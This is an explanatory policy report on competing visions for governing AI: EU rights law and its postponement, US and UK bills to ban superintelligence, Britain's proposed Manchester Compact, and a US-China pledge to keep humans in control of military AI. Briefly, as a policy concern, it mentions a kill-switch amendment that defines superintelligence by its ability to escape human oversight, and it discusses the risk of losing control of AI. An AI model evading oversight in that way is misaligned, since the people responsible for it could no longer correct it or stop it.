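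## Which visions of rights, limits and human control have gained official backing?

The European Union has given people some legal power to object to AI. Under its AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, anyone who thinks a company or public body has broken the rules can complain to a national authority. People can also demand an explanation of some decisions that AI systems helped to make about them. No other counter-vision has this much legal force. The table sorts five counter-visions by the strongest backing each has received.

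| Vision | Strongest backing so far | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protect people's rights | Binding EU law, an international convention and regulators with staff | Most duties for high-risk systems, which start in December 2027 |
| Ban or pause superintelligence | Bills in the US Congress and the UK Parliament | A national law |
| Keep humans in control | Declarations by heads of government, and British money and staff | Binding terms for the new declarations |
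| Reform institutions, which set the pace of change | Spending on some of the same aims | A government that openly adopts the argument |
| Protect human dignity | A papal encyclical | Legal force over states or companies |

### Rights in European law

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, if the provider manages the risks, keeps records and lets a person oversee the system. Many public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

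Smuha (2025) explains in *The European Union's AI Act* that the EU wanted both a competitive single market for AI and protection for its core values. This helps explain why much of the Act reads like product safety law. The Act usually expresses a right as a duty on the provider, and a provider that meets its duties can sell across the whole market.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must offer remedies to people whose rights it violates. But each country can choose whether to apply these obligations directly to private companies or address the risks in some other way. The convention does not cover national defence.

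*The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, summarises a 2023 study in which Onur Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the draft AI Act. He found competing visions of what AI is and how it relates to society, whether law can or should guide technology, and how far lawmakers should intervene in scientific and technical debates. Different groups framed their concerns differently, and they also disagreed with lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should affect the rules.

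Whether law can guide technology is closely related to the framing of AI as inevitable, because someone who thinks law can't guide it will ask only for help in adapting. The EU rejected that view by legislating at all. Bakiner's study is good evidence that several visions competed, but responses to a draft can't show which of them changed the final text.

Security was one area where other aims competed strongly with rights. *Sociotechnical imaginaries of artificial intelligence in EU law making* examines the Act's negotiations on crime and security, and draws on research showing that popular accounts of AI in crime control can hide its harms and idealise its abilities. The final Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks.

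### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The EU AI Act's rules for most high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also gave companies that build AI into regulated products another year, until 2 August 2028. The postponed rules include the requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems. Until that requirement applies, someone unfairly rejected by a hiring system will have to rely mostly on older laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

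The European Commission had argued that companies needed more time because the technical standards were not ready. In an open letter in July 2025, the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They got much of the delay they wanted, although the late standards would have been a problem even without lobbying.

The amendment also extended the Act by banning AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. So the EU was still willing to prohibit a use of AI that was obviously harmful and that few established companies depended on.

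In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) see a structural tension between the EU's binding AI Act and its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. "Technosolutionism" is the habit of treating social problems as ones that technology can fix. The tension is real, but the code is stronger than "voluntary" suggests, because a company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act's duties for general-purpose models and find another way to show that it does.

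### Bills to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators of the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

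The bill may cover much more than its name suggests. The press release describes systems that "surpass human intelligence", but *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, also includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition is closer to what the companies call AGI, and the strongest models of 2026 arguably meet it already. A court could then read a permanent ban on superintelligence as a ban on products that many people use at work.

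Some employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". A Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Not everyone who builds these companies' products, then, shares the companies' visions. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in early January.

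In December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". He urged his colleagues to pass existing proposals for a pause and a ban (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He accepted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". His argument is much like Clifford's "asymmetric bet" for Britain, except that Clifford fears investing too little, while Sanders fears building something nobody can control. The possible loss Sanders describes is larger, but he also says little about what a ban would sacrifice, for example in medical research.

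Limits on datacentres have had more success. By Giella's count, voters in the midterms passed 46 of 47 measures restricting datacentre development. Sanders has tried to connect this opposition to fears about advanced AI. The U.S. Senate bill he drafted in March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction until Congress passed safeguards. It cites the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in AI development and a later call to prohibit superintelligence. But many voters may object only to having a datacentre near their homes, and a company can often build in another county. Local measures could slow AI development if enough places adopted them, but they do not limit what a model may do.

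### The British campaign

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar ban on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill, and private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. ControlAI's own draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, combined the ban with powers to monitor AI development. Campaign groups, like companies, evidently offer legislators ready-made texts.

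More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the proposed ban on superintelligent AI. They also wanted him to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government refused to support the bill but was still considering narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

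Sobel and ControlAI have also proposed a more modest measure, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order datacentres to shut down in an AI emergency. The amendment defines superintelligence by capabilities such as escaping human oversight and compromising national security on its own. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says this could be the first legal definition of superintelligence, though the US executive branch has since adopted a very different one. The amendment has a better chance than the ban because it would change a bill the government intends to pass. But support from more than ten MPs is limited, and the government has announced a different amendment of its own.

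No national legislature appears to have banned superintelligence. The United States had a much weaker measure in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Burnham took up the campaigners' idea of using the G20, but not their proposed ban. On 30 November he urged countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants them to sign a "Manchester Compact", and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage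 those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact has more concrete support than most declarations. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement gives no separate figure for testing.

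Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models, but he placed no duty on them. The AI Act and a California law already require the largest developers to report serious incidents, so in this respect he is asking for less than some companies must do elsewhere. He has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

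The evidence that company leaders influenced him is unusually good. He spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before his announcement. His office attributes his warning that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI laboratories. However, the institute tests advanced models itself and briefed him separately, so he did not have to rely on the companies' claims.

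Burnham's vision overlaps heavily with the companies'. On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal for limits, *People must remain in control of the future*. Amodei has rejected the idea that humanity should "surrender human free will" to AI, and Alexandr Wang of Meta has warned about losing control.

Where there is disagreement, it is about who decides. Burnham says elected governments must shape AI's future. The power to stop a company from training a model would take a real decision away from the company, but the compact doesn't yet give government that power. Amodei wants a law that would, so on this point a company leader is currently asking for more than the British government has offered. Sobel's bill opposes the companies' vision much more clearly, because it would forbid what they are trying to build.

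### What the United States and China agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He first spoke of "any military decisions" but later in the same interview said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Under the second wording, a drone could still choose its own target in a small operation.

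Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's account said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had made a much narrower commitment, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House put it in writing.

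Neither government gave up the idea of a race. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. A promise to keep a person involved in military decisions is compatible with building AI as fast as possible, so it does little to challenge the companies' claim that if we do not build it, rivals will.

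Pope Leo XIV has set out a broader version of human control. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (2026). In October he told AI scientists that humans must continue to oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also said that many of the ethical principles are already known and the world needs institutions to put them into practice. The Catholic Church can spread this vision through its schools, hospitals and diplomats, but an encyclical doesn't bind governments.

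### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think AI will be transformative and its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo.

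Electricity is the usual example. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Similarly, a hospital with an excellent diagnostic model still has to decide who checks its results, who is liable for mistakes and how to change its staff's work.

This view conflicts with the inevitability frame because, under it, the outcome depends on institutions, which people can reform. Kapoor and his co-authors also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

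The argument is stronger for hospitals than for criminals who use AI to attack government departments, because the criminals need no committee's approval and can benefit from a better model on the day it comes out. The three researchers answer this by calling societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Self-improving AI is a harder case because, if it advanced quickly enough, institutions might not have time to become resilient.

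No government seems to have adopted the gradual view by name, but parts of it appear in policy. Like the gradual view, the Trump administration's Action Plan treats slow adoption by large organisations as decisive, although its main aim is to speed adoption up. The British government is closer to the argument about resilience. Its AI Security Institute studies "societal resilience" alongside catastrophic risks. After a suspected AI-enabled attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. His cyber security bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers would probably have done this after such an attack anyway, so it is weak evidence that the researchers influenced them.

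### Do the companies' opponents also treat AI's course as fixed?

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared how manifesto-style texts from three camps describe the future, the social order, the role of science and technology, and people's power to change course. They chose one text from each camp. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen wants to accelerate technology. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on present harms to marginalised communities.

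They judged the visions of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR to be deterministic. MIRI expects AI to lead to catastrophe unless governments agree on an "off switch". Andreessen expects markets and technology to lead to abundance unless regulators get in the way. DAIR expects AI to reproduce existing inequalities unless communities gain power over research.

This verdict gives too little weight to the word "unless". A passenger who says the car will crash unless the driver brakes does not think the crash is inevitable. MIRI and DAIR do treat the default course as largely settled, but both want people to change it, and DAIR explicitly defends the right not to build harmful systems. That is almost the opposite of telling a country that it can only adapt or lead. The verdict fits Andreessen, an ally of the AI industry, better. The study also uses only one text per camp, so it can't show how common such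 beliefs are among the companies' critics.

Oldenburg and Papyshev see a subtler determinism in the AI Act because it assumes lawmakers can identify high-risk uses in advance. Their warning is fair for any fixed list, but the Act lets the Commission add uses to its list and requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after selling them.

Their alternative is "pragmatic governance", in which regulators learn from what AI actually does. Officials would collect and publish cases of harm and benefit, try out policies on a small scale and revise them as evidence came in. Members of the public would help judge the results. People who suffered harm would also have better ways to complain and get compensation. At present few receive any, and those who do usually rely on other laws, such as intellectual property law.

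A disaster could leave nobody able to learn from it. Oldenburg and Papyshev respond that regulators can treat catastrophic scenarios as hypotheses to test and debate. They cite the US nuclear regulator, which models unlikely accidents and also updated its rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They concede that the comparison may fail, because people might get no second chance after losing control of an AI system.

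Pragmatic governance seems much better suited to hiring tools and credit scores, where regulators can correct a mistake after someone complains. It needs good records of what those systems did, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the duty to keep them, among other duties.
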